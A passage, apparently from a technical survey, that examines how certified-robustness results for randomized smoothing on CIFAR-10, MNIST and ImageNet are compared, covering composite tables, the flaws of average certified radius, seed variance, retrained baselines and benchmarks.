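2. Rescale the noisy image to the range the diffusion model expects at that step.
3. Let the model estimate the clean image in one go.
4. Classify the estimate with an off-the-shelf classifier.

Diffusion models commonly use pixel values from −1 to 1 rather than 0 to 1. This doubles every distance, so σ = 0.50 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 1.0 inside the model.

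On ImageNet, this system reached 71% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, 14 points above the previous best and 30 points above denoised smoothing. Even if each score came from a separate sample of 500 images, a 14-point gap would be between four and five standard errors, so the improvement is real, but its cause is hard to identify.

The previous best of 57% equals the figure that Zhai and colleagues report for MACER with a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights and was trained on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million labelled pictures. The diffusion model has around 550 million weights and the classifier another 300 million. The classifier was also trained on ImageNet-22K, which has more than ten times as many pictures as ImageNet. A table that lists both results therefore compares different training methods, model sizes and amounts of data at once.

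Both systems denoise and then classify, so the 30-point gain over denoised smoothing suggests that the quality of the denoiser and classifier matters a great deal. Fine-tuning the same large classifier with Gaussian noise and certifying it without a denoiser would show how much denoising contributes. Pairing the diffusion model with an ordinary ResNet-50 would show how much the classifier contributes. Neither contribution can be measured by re-certifying a ResNet-50 checkpoint from 2019.

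Two rows with the same number of noisy copies, n, can also require very different amounts of computation. With a ResNet-50, 100,000 copies mean 100,000 passes through a fairly small network, whereas the diffusion system passes each copy through more than thirty times as many weights. *DensePure* (2022), a later method, adds more computation by denoising each copy several times with different random choices and then taking a majority vote among the resulting labels.

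### When the whole system is what counts

A good reply to all of these objections is that someone who needs a robust classifier wants to know which available system works best, and has no reason to care whether that is due to the loss function, the data or the size of the network. From this point of view, handicapping the diffusion system with a small classifier would be artificial. Large pre-trained networks are free to download, and a method that can use them without further training has a practical advantage over one that cannot.

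The reply supports the claims that a particular combination of networks has the highest certified accuracy so far and that users can get this accuracy without training anything themselves. It does not support the claim that denoising is a better approach than SmoothAdv or MACER, because such a table doesn't show what those methods would achieve with the same classifier and data. A researcher deciding which method to develop further needs to know that.

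A comparison of whole systems must also account for the resources each one needs. A system that needs thirty times the memory may be unusable on a small device, where the ResNet-50 row is still the relevant one. Pre-training on everyday photographs may help less with medical scans, so a system that leads on ImageNet may not lead on those scans.

Clean and certified accuracy must also come from the same classifier. Qiu and colleagues emphasise that their single network combines 98.0% accuracy on clean images with 80.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.25. However, the 98.0% is the accuracy of the base classifier without noise, which has no certificate. The smoothed classifier, which has the 80.1% certified accuracy, classifies 90.2% of clean images correctly, and a user who wants the guarantee has to accept that lower accuracy.

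## How noise level and summary metric change the ranking

Even when every network in a comparison has the same architecture, training data and test images, researchers still have to choose which noise levels to include in the table and how to summarize each network's results. Most papers follow one of two conventions. Some give each method one row per noise level σ, so each row describes a single network. Others give each method a single row that lists, at each radius, the highest certified accuracy that any of its networks reached.

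### Rows that belong to no single network

Salman and colleagues use the single-row form for their main SmoothAdv results. Their appendices also give the accuracy on unaltered images and the abstention rate of the network behind each entry. The table shows five of the nine CIFAR-10 entries, in per cent.

| Radius | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best certified accuracy | 73 | 48 | 33 | 24 | 16 |
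| Same network, unaltered images | 85 | 75 | 53 | 53 | 44 |
| Same network, abstention rate | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 13.2 |

The abstention rates take seven different values across the nine radii, so at least seven networks contributed to the row. The network in the first column must have had σ = 0.12, because none of their σ = 0.25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone classifies more than 82% of unaltered images correctly. The largest certifiable radius at σ = 0.12 is 0.46, so this network would score zero in every other column.

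The area under the whole row, up to radius 2.25, is about 0.93. The highest average certified radius (ACR) that Jeong and Shin measured for a released SmoothAdv network is 0.785. A reader who mistakes the row for one classifier's results would therefore infer an ACR nearly a fifth higher than that of the best of those networks.

This mistake is easier to make when others copy the numbers. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) takes its baselines from a benchmark survey and lists SmoothAdv with 86.2% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 34.8% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. The two figures almost certainly come from different networks. Certifying radius 1.0 with the usual 100,000 noisy copies requires a σ of at least 0.26, and Salman and colleagues' networks at σ = 0.50 stay below 70% on unaltered images when trained on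 CIFAR-10 alone. Even with extra data, the networks behind their best results at radius 1.0 reach only 51% to 62% on unaltered images. Salman and colleagues report the 86.2% for a network they picked for its certified accuracy at radius 0.435.

The single-row form also takes a separate maximum at each radius, so a method with hundreds of trained networks benefits from luck more often than one with four. It suits a reader who knows before training which attack size matters and can train a network for that size, but it overstates performance for anyone who needs one classifier to handle both small and large attacks.

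### What a fixed noise level hides

A table with one row per σ avoids composites, but comparing methods at the same σ can also mislead. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) argue that two methods at the same σ may trade accuracy for robustness very differently, so a user cannot tell whether a higher ACR is worth the loss in accuracy. They propose adjusting each method's σ until all methods have the same accuracy on unaltered images, then comparing their ACRs.

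The clearest example compares Gaussian noise with uniform noise. Uniform noise is known to be the better choice in theory when attacks are measured by l1 distance (the sum of the absolute pixel changes), which is also how the average certified radii (ACRs) here are measured.

| Noise | σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | ACR (l1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 76.4% | 0.430 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 86.4% | 0.331 |
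| Uniform | 1.00 | 75.2% | 0.967 |

Gaussian noise looks better when the methods are compared at equal σ, but uniform noise has more than twice the ACR when they are compared at roughly equal accuracy. Much of this reversal is due to the maximum l1 radius each method can certify. At σ = 0.25, that maximum is 0.43 for uniform noise (√3σ) and 0.95 for Gaussian noise.

The effect is milder in ordinary l2 comparisons. Nandi and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at many values of σ, using either Gaussian training or consistency regularization, and matched them by accuracy. The last column shows their own method, which trains on a mixture of Gaussian and uniform noise.

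| Accuracy on unaltered images | Gaussian: σ, ACR | Consistency: σ, ACR | Nandi and colleagues: ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 46% | 1.00, 0.492 | 1.00, 0.762 | 0.769 |
| about 50% | 0.84, 0.513 | 0.81, 0.762 | 0.768 |
| about 56% | 0.73, 0.521 | 0.68, 0.761 | 0.762 |
| about 60% | 0.62, 0.527 | 0.57, 0.734 | 0.742 |
| about 65% | 0.50, 0.508 | 0.48, 0.707 | 0.708 |
| about 71% | 0.39, 0.503 | 0.37, 0.648 | 0.637 |
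| about 74% | 0.30, 0.455 | 0.25, 0.545 | 0.556 |

For consistency regularization, σ = 0.68 gives the same ACR as σ = 1.00 and almost ten points more accuracy, but the usual tables report nothing between σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00. Gaussian training, the older baseline, has its highest ACR near σ = 0.62, so its ACR in the standard σ = 1.00 row is also below its best.

Nandi and colleagues write that their method has a significantly higher ACR in all cases. This holds for l1 radii, but for l2 radii its lead is never more than 0.011, and it is behind at 71% accuracy.

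Matching by accuracy also changes the gap between SmoothAdv and consistency regularization. At σ = 0.50, the best released SmoothAdv network, which classifies 53% of unaltered images correctly, trails Jeong and Shin's consistency network by 0.020 and the network in the 56% row above by 0.044. At σ = 1.00, SmoothAdv's lead shrinks from 0.043 to 0.023 when it is compared with the row of the same accuracy. The order stays the same in both cases, though these comparisons mix training runs from different groups.

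The proposal requires anyone who relies on released checkpoints to train new baselines, because nobody has released any for σ = 0.68 or 0.84. Nandi and colleagues also tried certifying an existing checkpoint at a different σ from the one it was trained with, which takes less compute but changes the accuracy very little.

| Training | Training σ | Certification σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | ACR |
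|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.00 | 1.00 | 45.9% | 0.492 |
| Gaussian | 1.00 | 0.80 | 47.0% | 0.531 |
| Consistency | 0.25 | 0.25 | 74.4% | 0.545 |
| Consistency | 0.25 | 0.30 | 72.8% | 0.584 |

Both networks gain 0.039 in ACR without any new training. The Gaussian network classifies more reliably under the weaker noise, which more than makes up for the smaller σ in the radius formula. The consistency network has many images near the maximum certifiable radius, and a larger σ raises that maximum. A gain of 0.039 is larger than many published differences between training methods, so an author who tunes the certification σ for a new method should also tune it for the old checkpoints, which is impossible if the old results are only copied.

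Choosing σ separately for each image would remove the need to pick one value, but the proof assumes the same σ for an image and every image near it. If an attacker's small change also alters σ, the guarantee no longer follows. Sun and colleagues note that early methods of this kind were usually not rigorous, while some later ones are sound. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also chooses σ per image and trains a separate estimator for the noise variance.

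### A constant classifier with an unlimited ACR

Nandi and colleagues still rank methods by average certified radius (ACR), although Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using it.

They start with a theorem. For any target M, however large, there is a number of noisy copies n at which a classifier that always returns the same class has an ACR above M. Such a classifier gives the same answer on every noisy copy, so it always reaches the ceiling σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), and the ceiling rises without limit as n grows. With K classes, the most common class covers at least 1/K of the test images, so

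ACR ≥ (σ/K)Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

(Anyone who wants the n for a given M should solve this inequality directly, because the formula in the published proof has its fraction upside down.)

The ceiling on the certified radius rises so slowly with the number of noisy copies that the theorem doesn't matter in practice on CIFAR-10. With ten equally common classes, σ = 1 and the usual 100,000 copies per image, the constant classifier's ACR is 0.38. It would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ copies per image to reach 0.84, the highest CIFAR-10 ACR that Sun and colleagues report.

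The problem is more serious with two classes. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier, which is right on half of a balanced dataset, with one that is right on every image and on 90% of each image's noisy copies. They set σ = 1 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

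The order changes twice as the number of copies grows. More copies help the 90% classifier by tightening its bound, but its radius can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28. They help the constant classifier by raising the largest radius that can be certified. The constant classifier stays ahead beyond 200 copies, and at 100,000 its ACR is about 1.9, compared with about 1.27 for the 90% classifier.

The reversals in this example are tiny, at most 0.021, and occur with far fewer copies than the standard 100,000, so they don't affect comparisons between papers that both use that number. The result at 100,000 is harder to dismiss, because ACR gives a much higher score to a classifier that is wrong half the time.

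But certified accuracy also favors the constant classifier at large radii. At radius 1.5, the constant classifier scores 50% and the other scores zero. If 80% of the test data belongs to one class, a classifier that always predicts that class has a certified accuracy of 80% at every radius up to the ceiling. This weakens the reason *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives for reporting certified accuracy, which is that a classifier that falls back on the majority class under noise cannot score well unless it is also correct. Accuracy for each class would show that a classifier gets only the majority class right, but neither certified accuracy nor ACR includes it.

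### Why easy images dominate the average

An image adds to the ACR only if the base classifier correctly classifies more than half of the image's noisy copies. The radius grows faster as that share, p_A, approaches 1. Its slope is about 2.5σ at p_A = 0.5, 37σ at 0.99 and 300σ at 0.999. Near the highest p_A that 100,000 copies can certify, the slope is more than a thousand times its value at 0.5.

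Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image increases its radius from about 2.3σ to 3.0σ. This adds as much to the ACR as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 on another image, which turns a wrong answer into a correct, certified one. Raising p_A from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing. Selecting methods by ACR therefore tends to favour those that raise p_A on images where it is already high.

Sun and colleagues checked whether existing methods favor easy images. On CIFAR-10, every newer method they tested leaves more images with p_A near 0 and near 1 than Gaussian training does. They also compared the size of each image's gradient at σ = 0.50, which measures how strongly the image influences the weights during training. Under Gaussian training, gradients for easy images (p_A above one half) are 0.45 times as large as those for difficult ones. The ratio is 0.78 for consistency regularization, about 1 for SmoothAdv,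 and 4.28 for CAT-RS, a later method that uses different losses for easy and hard images. All the newer methods give easy images more relative influence than Gaussian training does, but the ratio does not follow ACR closely. Consistency regularization has a higher ACR than SmoothAdv in this comparison but a lower ratio.

A survey by Sun and colleagues suggests that claims of the best results often depended on the metric. It covers 13 general-purpose papers from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024, all of which used CERTIFY. Ten of the 13 changed the network or its training and claimed the best results so far. Eight of those ten reported ACR, and seven made the claim without improving certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues count these seven claims as resting on ACR alone, which is a strict reading because a paper could also base its claim on better accuracy at most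 radii.

### Training without the hard images

To test whether easy images are enough, Sun and colleagues changed Gaussian training in three ways:

1. After 60 or 70 of the 150 epochs, they discarded every training image with a p_A below 0.4 (0.5 at σ = 0.25). This removed 9% of the CIFAR-10 training set at σ = 0.25, 20% at 0.50 and 42% at 1.00.
2. Every ten epochs they estimated the certified radius of the remaining images and then showed the network those with large radii more often.
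3. They replaced random noise with adversarial noise. For each noisy copy they searched for noise of the same overall size that makes the network fail, so that even easy images kept providing something to learn.

The table gives the ACR and, in brackets, the percentage of unaltered CIFAR-10 images that the smoothed classifier gets right.

| σ | Gaussian training | CAT-RS | All three changes | Without adversarial noise |
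|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.486 (81.3) | 0.562 (76.3) | 0.564 (76.6) | 0.523 (81.1) |
| 0.50 | 0.562 (68.7) | 0.757 (62.3) | 0.760 (59.3) | 0.672 (68.5) |
| 1.00 | 0.534 (51.5) | 0.815 (43.2) | 0.844 (42.0) | 0.736 (48.8) |

With all three changes, the network has the highest ACR at every noise level, but its leads at the two lower levels are very small. On ImageNet, a version without the reweighting step achieves 85% to 97% of the best method's ACR gain over Gaussian training. A training method can therefore reach a high ACR without focusing on the hard images.

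The full method scores 4.7 to 9.5 points lower than Gaussian training on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. At σ = 0.50, it is the worst of the seven methods tested when p_A is below 0.75. At σ = 1.00, about 40% of its ACR lead over Gaussian training comes from radii above 2.5, which the published table does not cover.

But the last column complicates the argument. Discarding and reweighting lower accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.2 points at the two lower noise levels, and they raise certified accuracy at every other radius in the table. At σ = 0.50 and radius 0.50, for example, it rises from 45.7% to 51.0%. Ignoring a fifth of the training images in this way produced a better classifier for nearly every purpose, so its higher ACR was justified. Most of the lost accuracy at these noise levels comes from the adversarial noise. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made real progress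 at large radii.

### Reporting the distribution of p_A

Sun and colleagues suggest two replacements for ACR. If everyone uses the same n and α, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across noise levels, as Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues did for their diffusion system. Readers of this single-row form need to know which network produced each entry. If the certification budget varies, they recommend reporting the distribution of p_A, which gives, for every value p, the fraction of test images for which the base classifier correctly classifies at least a fraction p of the noisy copies.

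Anyone with this distribution can work out certified accuracy for other budgets without running the network again. Suppose a small device can process only 100 noisy copies of each image. To be certified at radius 0.5 with σ = 1 and α = 0.01, an image then needs a p_A of about 0.81. For Sun and colleagues' network, 31.6% of the test images reach that value, so its certified accuracy would be at about that level, compared with 36.5% at the usual budget. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) similarly uses the distribution of p_A to derive the average loss in certified accuracy when n is smaller.

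For a single network, the distribution of p_A above one half is the certified-accuracy curve with a different scale on its horizontal axis. Radius r corresponds to p_A = Φ(r/σ), apart from the small safety margin for sampling error.

| Radius | p_A at σ = 0.25 | p_A at σ = 0.50 | p_A at σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.977 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.9987 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
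| 1.00 | – | 0.977 | 0.84 |

A full distribution of p_A is much more detailed than a printed table, especially at low noise. At σ = 0.25, a table with radii in steps of 0.25 has no entry between p_A = 0.5 and 0.84, yet Gaussian training does best between 0.5 and about 0.65. The distribution does not help in choosing σ, because the same p_A corresponds to different radii at different noise levels.

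The metrics someone can compute for an older method depend on what its inventors released. With a checkpoint, one can rerun the noisy copies and save the votes, which gives the whole distribution of vote shares, including those below one half, but takes as much computation as certification. Per-image logs give every share above one half, since the formula turns each radius back into a vote share. A published curve gives a few points on the distribution. A copied ACR gives none, because very different distributions can have the same average. For example, at σ = 1.00, Sun and colleagues list ACRs of 0.760 for MACER and 0.757 for consistency regularization, but MACER classifies only 39.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 45.7% for consistency regularization.

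The distribution of p_A often doesn't rank one method above another. Sun and colleagues call one network better than another only if its share is higher at every p_A from 0.5 upwards. Their CIFAR-10 results cover seven methods at three noise levels, which gives 63 comparisons between methods at the same σ. One method is ahead at every printed radius in only nine of them. By this standard, CAT-RS beats SmoothMix at σ = 0.50 and 1.00, for instance, but no newer method beats Gaussian training at any σ.

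### The case for one number

Researchers continue to use both curves and single numbers. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), which appeared after Sun and colleagues' paper, reports ACR as a measure of overall robustness next to certified accuracy. Among papers from 2026, *CEAR* sets out certified accuracies for each noise level. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* re-certifies a released checkpoint and reports the share of correct answers above each radius. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* shows certified accuracy for one σ per method, which it selects by the area under the curve. For classification that area is the ACR. (Confusingly, the same paper uses "ACR" as the abbreviation for absolute certified accuracy.)

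Choosing a setting in the regression paper requires a single number, because a criterion that leaves most pairs unranked cannot be used to select among SmoothAdv's 640 combinations of settings. Nandi and colleagues also defend ACR as a summary of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They argue that a larger σ gives longer radii to the images the classifier gets right but makes it fail on more images, so it does not automatically raise the ACR.

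ACR divided by the ceiling is the average certified accuracy over attack sizes spread evenly between zero and the ceiling. Few users face attacks spread like that, and the range quadruples when σ goes from 0.25 to 1.00. The obvious fix is to average over a range chosen in advance. The table reports this average for radii from 0 to 1, using Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results with straight lines between their published points.

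| Training method | ACR, σ = 0.50 | Mean certified accuracy to radius 1 (%), σ = 0.50 | Mean certified accuracy to radius 1 (%), σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 45.9 | 48.6 |
| MACER | 0.680 | 49.6 | 52.9 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 49.7 | 54.4 |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 49.2 | 54.3 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 50.6 | 56.2 |
| Modified Gaussian, all three changes | 0.760 | 49.5 | 56.4 |
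| Modified Gaussian, no adversarial noise | 0.672 | 50.8 | 52.3 |

At σ = 0.50, the network with the highest ACR drops to sixth of eight, and the one trained without adversarial noise rises from seventh to first. The top seven are within 1.6 points, so their order means little. All seven stay more than three points ahead of Gaussian training, so the improvement over the oldest baseline does not depend on very large radii.

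The choice of σ matters more than most of the differences between methods. Every method in the table has a higher ACR at σ = 0.50 than at σ = 0.25, but a lower mean certified accuracy up to radius 1. For someone worried about attacks up to that size, choosing σ by ACR would therefore lose between 1.5 and 7 points of mean certified accuracy.

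## Retraining baselines and variation between runs

A neural network's initial weights are random, and so are the order of the training images, the way the code crops and flips them, and the noise it adds. Training again with a different random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) therefore gives a different network with slightly different certified radii. A checkpoint comes from a single training run, and most published rankings compare one run per method.

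### Repeating a measurement and repeating a method

Re-certifying a checkpoint measures the certified robustness of one network again, which can expose a wrong figure, as it did for MACER. It cannot show whether the training method would produce an equally good network again, because every re-certification uses the same weights.

Retraining a baseline repeats the method, and several runs with different seeds show the typical result and how far a single run may differ from it. Retraining by another group also tests whether the published description and code are enough to reproduce the result.

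Suppose the results of methods A and B vary between runs with standard deviations s_A and s_B. When a researcher compares the mean of k runs of A with one checkpoint of B, the standard error of the gap due to luck in training is

√(s_A²/k + s_B²).

Extra runs of the new method reduce only that method's contribution to the standard error of the difference. If both methods have a standard deviation of 0.002 between runs, the standard error is 0.0028 with one run of each and 0.0022 with five runs of the new one. It can't fall below 0.002 unless someone trains the old method again.

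### Five runs per method on MNIST

Jeong and Shin compared single runs in their main results, as the earlier papers had. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they also trained each method with five seeds. The table gives the single-run ACR at σ = 1.00, then the five-seed mean and standard deviation at each noise level.

| Training method | Single run, σ = 1.00 | Five runs, σ = 1.00 | Five runs, σ = 0.50 | Five runs, σ = 0.25 |
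|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.620 | 1.6184 ± 0.0021 | 1.5581 ± 0.0016 | 0.9108 ± 0.0003 |
| Stability training | 1.634 | 1.6341 ± 0.0018 | 1.5719 ± 0.0028 | 0.9152 ± 0.0007 |
| MACER | 1.570 | 1.5950 ± 0.0051 | 1.5899 ± 0.0069 | 0.9201 ± 0.0006 |
| Gaussian with consistency | 1.740 | 1.7376 ± 0.0017 | 1.6549 ± 0.0011 | 0.9279 ± 0.0003 |
| SmoothAdv | 1.779 | 1.7786 ± 0.0017 | 1.6872 ± 0.0007 | 0.9322 ± 0.0005 |
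| SmoothAdv with consistency | 1.819 | 1.8163 ± 0.0020 | 1.6957 ± 0.0005 | 0.9323 ± 0.0001 |

The standard deviations run from 0.0001 to 0.0069, and most gaps between methods are far larger. Ranking the six methods at each noise level gives 15 gaps between neighbours, 13 of which exceed four standard errors of a single-run comparison. The exceptions are at σ = 0.25, where the two SmoothAdv rows are tied, and at σ = 0.50, where MACER leads stability training by about 2.4 standard errors.

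MACER at σ = 1.00 gives a reason not to rely on these small spreads. Its single-run ACR of 1.570 is 0.025 below the five-seed mean, or almost five standard deviations. The certified accuracies in the same row imply an ACR of about 1.57, so the figure is not a misprint. It also cannot come from one of the five runs, because no member of a set of five can lie more than two standard deviations from the set's mean. Jeong and Shin must therefore have trained at least one more network, and they do not say whether its settings were the same.

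Chance is still a possible explanation. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and if we allow for that, a sixth run would land this far from the mean about once in 90 tries. With 18 entries in the table, the probability of at least one such outlier is nearly one in five. The methods rank in the same order in the single runs and the means, but MACER trails Gaussian training by 0.050 in the single runs and by only 0.023 in the means.

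### What MNIST shows about harder datasets

MNIST results can show that a method is unstable. MACER has the largest spread between runs at the two higher noise levels, about two and a half times that of the next method. A researcher who sees this on an easy dataset should expect it on others.

The standard deviations measured on MNIST do not apply to CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The MNIST experiments use the very small LeNet network, and at σ = 0.25 every method classifies over 99% of the digits correctly and has an ACR between 0.91 and 0.94. These ACRs have little room to vary because they are just below 0.95, the maximum that CERTIFY can return. On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer network misclassifies a quarter to more than half of the images, depending on σ.

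Training that is stable on MNIST can be unstable on CIFAR-10. At σ = 1.00 with a penalty strength of 2, stability training classifies 96.5% of unaltered MNIST digits correctly, and its ACR hardly changes across five seeds. With the same settings on CIFAR-10, it classifies only 17.0% of images correctly. The ranking of methods can also differ between the datasets. MACER is worse than Gaussian training on MNIST at σ = 1.00 but much better on CIFAR-10, where Jeong and Shin measured an ACR of 0.744 for MACER and 0.542 for Gaussian training.

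### Three runs on CIFAR-10

Sun and colleagues repeated their own method, the modified Gaussian training that concentrates on easy images, with three seeds on CIFAR-10. They did not do the same for the methods they compared it with, the strongest of which is CAT-RS, in the last column.

| σ | ACR in the main comparison | Mean ± standard deviation, three runs | CAT-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.564 | 0.5613 ± 0.0022 | 0.562 |
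| 0.50 | 0.760 | 0.7587 ± 0.0011 | 0.757 |
| 1.00 | 0.844 | 0.8434 ± 0.0003 | 0.815 |

All three headline figures are above the mean of the repeated runs. A small drop on repetition is normal when researchers pick settings by their results, and at σ = 0.50 the reported network has the highest ACR in the published sweeps over which hard images to discard and when. At σ = 0.25, the drop puts the new method just below CAT-RS. The method is reported to have the highest ACR at every noise level, but its lead is secure only at σ = 1.00, where it is 0.028.

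Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to about six times the observed one, so the 0.0003 at σ = 1.00 may be low by chance. For this method on CIFAR-10, 0.002 seems a reasonable working figure for the spread.

The ACR also averages out some of the variation. At σ = 1.00, accuracy on unaltered images has a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points, and certified accuracy varies by 0.1 to 0.4 points at other radii. Runs that gain at small radii must lose at large ones, because if a lucky run were better at every radius, the ACR would have a standard deviation of about 0.006, twenty times the reported one. A stable ACR therefore does not mean that a one-point lead in certified accuracy at a single radius would survive retraining.

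Sun and colleagues also seem to have independently reproduced the published ACRs for consistency regularization to within 0.005. They used released weights where they could and otherwise retrained with the original settings. Their ACRs at the three noise levels are 0.547, 0.716 and 0.757, while Jeong and Shin report 0.552, 0.720 and 0.756 for λ = 20, 10 and 10. The networks are almost certainly different, because at σ = 1.00 they classify 45.7% and 46.3% of unaltered images correctly, and two measurements of the same weights on the full test set would agree more closely.

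MACER's figures agree less well. Sun and colleagues list 0.529, 0.680 and 0.760, compared with 0.531, 0.691 and 0.744 for the released networks. The accuracies also differ, so Sun and colleagues probably used different weights, but it is unclear where those came from. The difference at σ = 1.00 is enough to reverse a ranking, since MACER is 0.012 behind consistency regularization with Jeong and Shin's figures and 0.003 ahead with those of Sun and colleagues.

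None of these papers reports repeated runs on ImageNet, where sampling error on the usual 500 test images is likely to be larger than variation between seeds, unless the methods are compared on the same images.

### A retrained baseline that got stronger

Results for Gaussian training show how much a change of recipe can matter. Jeong and Shin certified the networks that Cohen and colleagues released. Sun and colleagues trained new networks with the same 110-layer architecture for 150 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten every 50 epochs. They also computed the loss on four noisy copies of each training image instead of one, because recent methods commonly use four. The table gives the ACR, with the accuracy on unaltered images (%) in brackets.

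| σ | Released networks | Retrained with four copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.424 (76.6) | 0.486 (81.3) |
| 0.50 | 0.525 (65.7) | 0.562 (68.7) |
| 1.00 | 0.542 (47.2) | 0.534 (51.5) |

The gains of 0.062 and 0.037 at the lower noise levels are many times larger than any plausible variation between seeds. The additional noisy copies are one likely cause, but the number of epochs also changed, and Sun and colleagues do not separate the two effects. The released network's row at σ = 1.00 was probably computed on 500 images, so the small drop there is uninformative.

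Newer methods have a smaller lead over the stronger, retrained baseline. At σ = 0.25, consistency regularization leads the released Gaussian network by 0.128 in Jeong and Shin's results and the retrained one by 0.061 in those of Sun and colleagues. About half of the apparent advantage over Gaussian training came from the older recipe used for the released network.

Sun and colleagues also mix the two baselines within one paper. Their ablation study starts from the retrained Gaussian network at σ = 0.25 and 1.00, but at σ = 0.50 it lists an ACR of 0.525 and the same certified accuracies as the released network. Discarding hard images raises the ACR at that noise level to 0.627, a gain of 0.102 over the released network but only 0.065 over the retrained one. More than a third of the apparent effect therefore comes from the choice of baseline.

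The retrained network also helps explain the Gaussian row in the MACER paper, whose accuracies fall too steeply at large radii to be the released network's. These are the certified accuracies at σ = 1.00.

| Network | r = 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian row in the MACER paper | 14 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Released, certified by Jeong and Shin | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 7.6 |
| Retrained by Sun and colleagues | 13.1 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 |

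The row in the MACER paper looks much more like the results of a retrained network than those of the released one. This makes it more likely that Zhai and colleagues reported results from a Gaussian network they trained themselves, though it is not proof.

### When retraining fails

Retraining can also produce a much weaker baseline, or none at all. Jeong and Shin had to cut MACER's penalty weight from 16 to 6 on MNIST at σ = 1.00, but they don't describe the failure at 16 or say how many attempts they made. Their five-seed standard deviation of 0.0051 is for MACER at the lower weight, so it doesn't measure how often training fails at the published weight.

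Training can fail abruptly when the noise level or a hyperparameter changes. A penalty strength of 2 ruins stability training on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.00, although it is the best value Jeong and Shin tried at the two lower noise levels. Similarly, the ACR of consistency regularization on MNIST at σ = 1.00 collapses beyond λ = 20, reaching 0.456 at λ = 50, where the network classifies only 15.2% of the digits correctly.

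A failed training run is obvious when the network classifies only 15% of digits correctly, but a partial failure is harder to spot because a network that is five points worse than it should be looks like an ordinary weak baseline. Researchers can check for this by comparing the new run with a released checkpoint.

### Benchmarks with common rules

One remedy is for a single group to evaluate every method under the same rules. Li, Xie and Li (2020) did this for measurement in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security). They built a toolkit for more than 20 approaches to certified robustness. For smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10, they drew 500 test images at random and used 100,000 noisy copies of each. They reported certified accuracies for 110-layer networks, including networks trained with ADRE, another method that adds a regularization term to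 the training loss.

| Training method | r = 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 61.2 | 43.2 | 32.0 | 22.4 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ADRE | 68.0 | 50.2 | 37.8 | 30.2 | 23.0 | 17.0 |
| MACER | 68.8 | 52.6 | 40.4 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 25.0 |
| SmoothAdv | 73.0 | 57.8 | 48.2 | 37.2 | 33.6 | 28.2 |

The three newer methods keep a clear lead over Gaussian training, and SmoothAdv is ahead of MACER at every radius. But each row probably combines networks with different noise levels, which favours SmoothAdv because it has so many networks to choose from.

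Li, Xie and Li evaluated all the methods in the same way but kept the default hyperparameters from each method's own paper. They used the original code where it was available and otherwise wrote their own, which they adjusted until it matched the reported performance. Code adjusted this way can't serve as an independent check on that performance, and the comparison doesn't show whether an older method could have done better.

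The same benchmark shows how much such a default can matter. Gaussian training on a different architecture, a wide residual network, reaches 68.8% at radius 0.25, the same as MACER on the 110-layer network. (The separate leaderboard in *SoK* takes its figures from publications up to August 2022, so it has all the usual problems of copied results.)

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, went further and retrained every method. Their benchmark covers deterministic certified training, which trains networks so that a verifier can prove robustness by bounding their outputs, without smoothing or random sampling. The attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. The oldest method in the comparison, interval bound propagation (IBP), tracks the range of possible values through the network layer by layer.

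All six certified training methods used the same seven-layer architecture and verifier, and a common training schedule for each dataset and ε. Mao and colleagues retuned each method, searching over six strengths of one regularization term and four weights for the robust part of the loss. They also searched over method-specific settings, such as three values of the main coefficient in MTL-IBP, one of the newest methods. They narrowed the search where they judged from experience that it was safe. The table compares published and retrained certified accuracies (%).

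| Data and ε | IBP, published | IBP, retrained | Best other, published | Best other, retrained | Lead over IBP, published | Lead over IBP, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95 | 98.26 | 98.39 | 98.52 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
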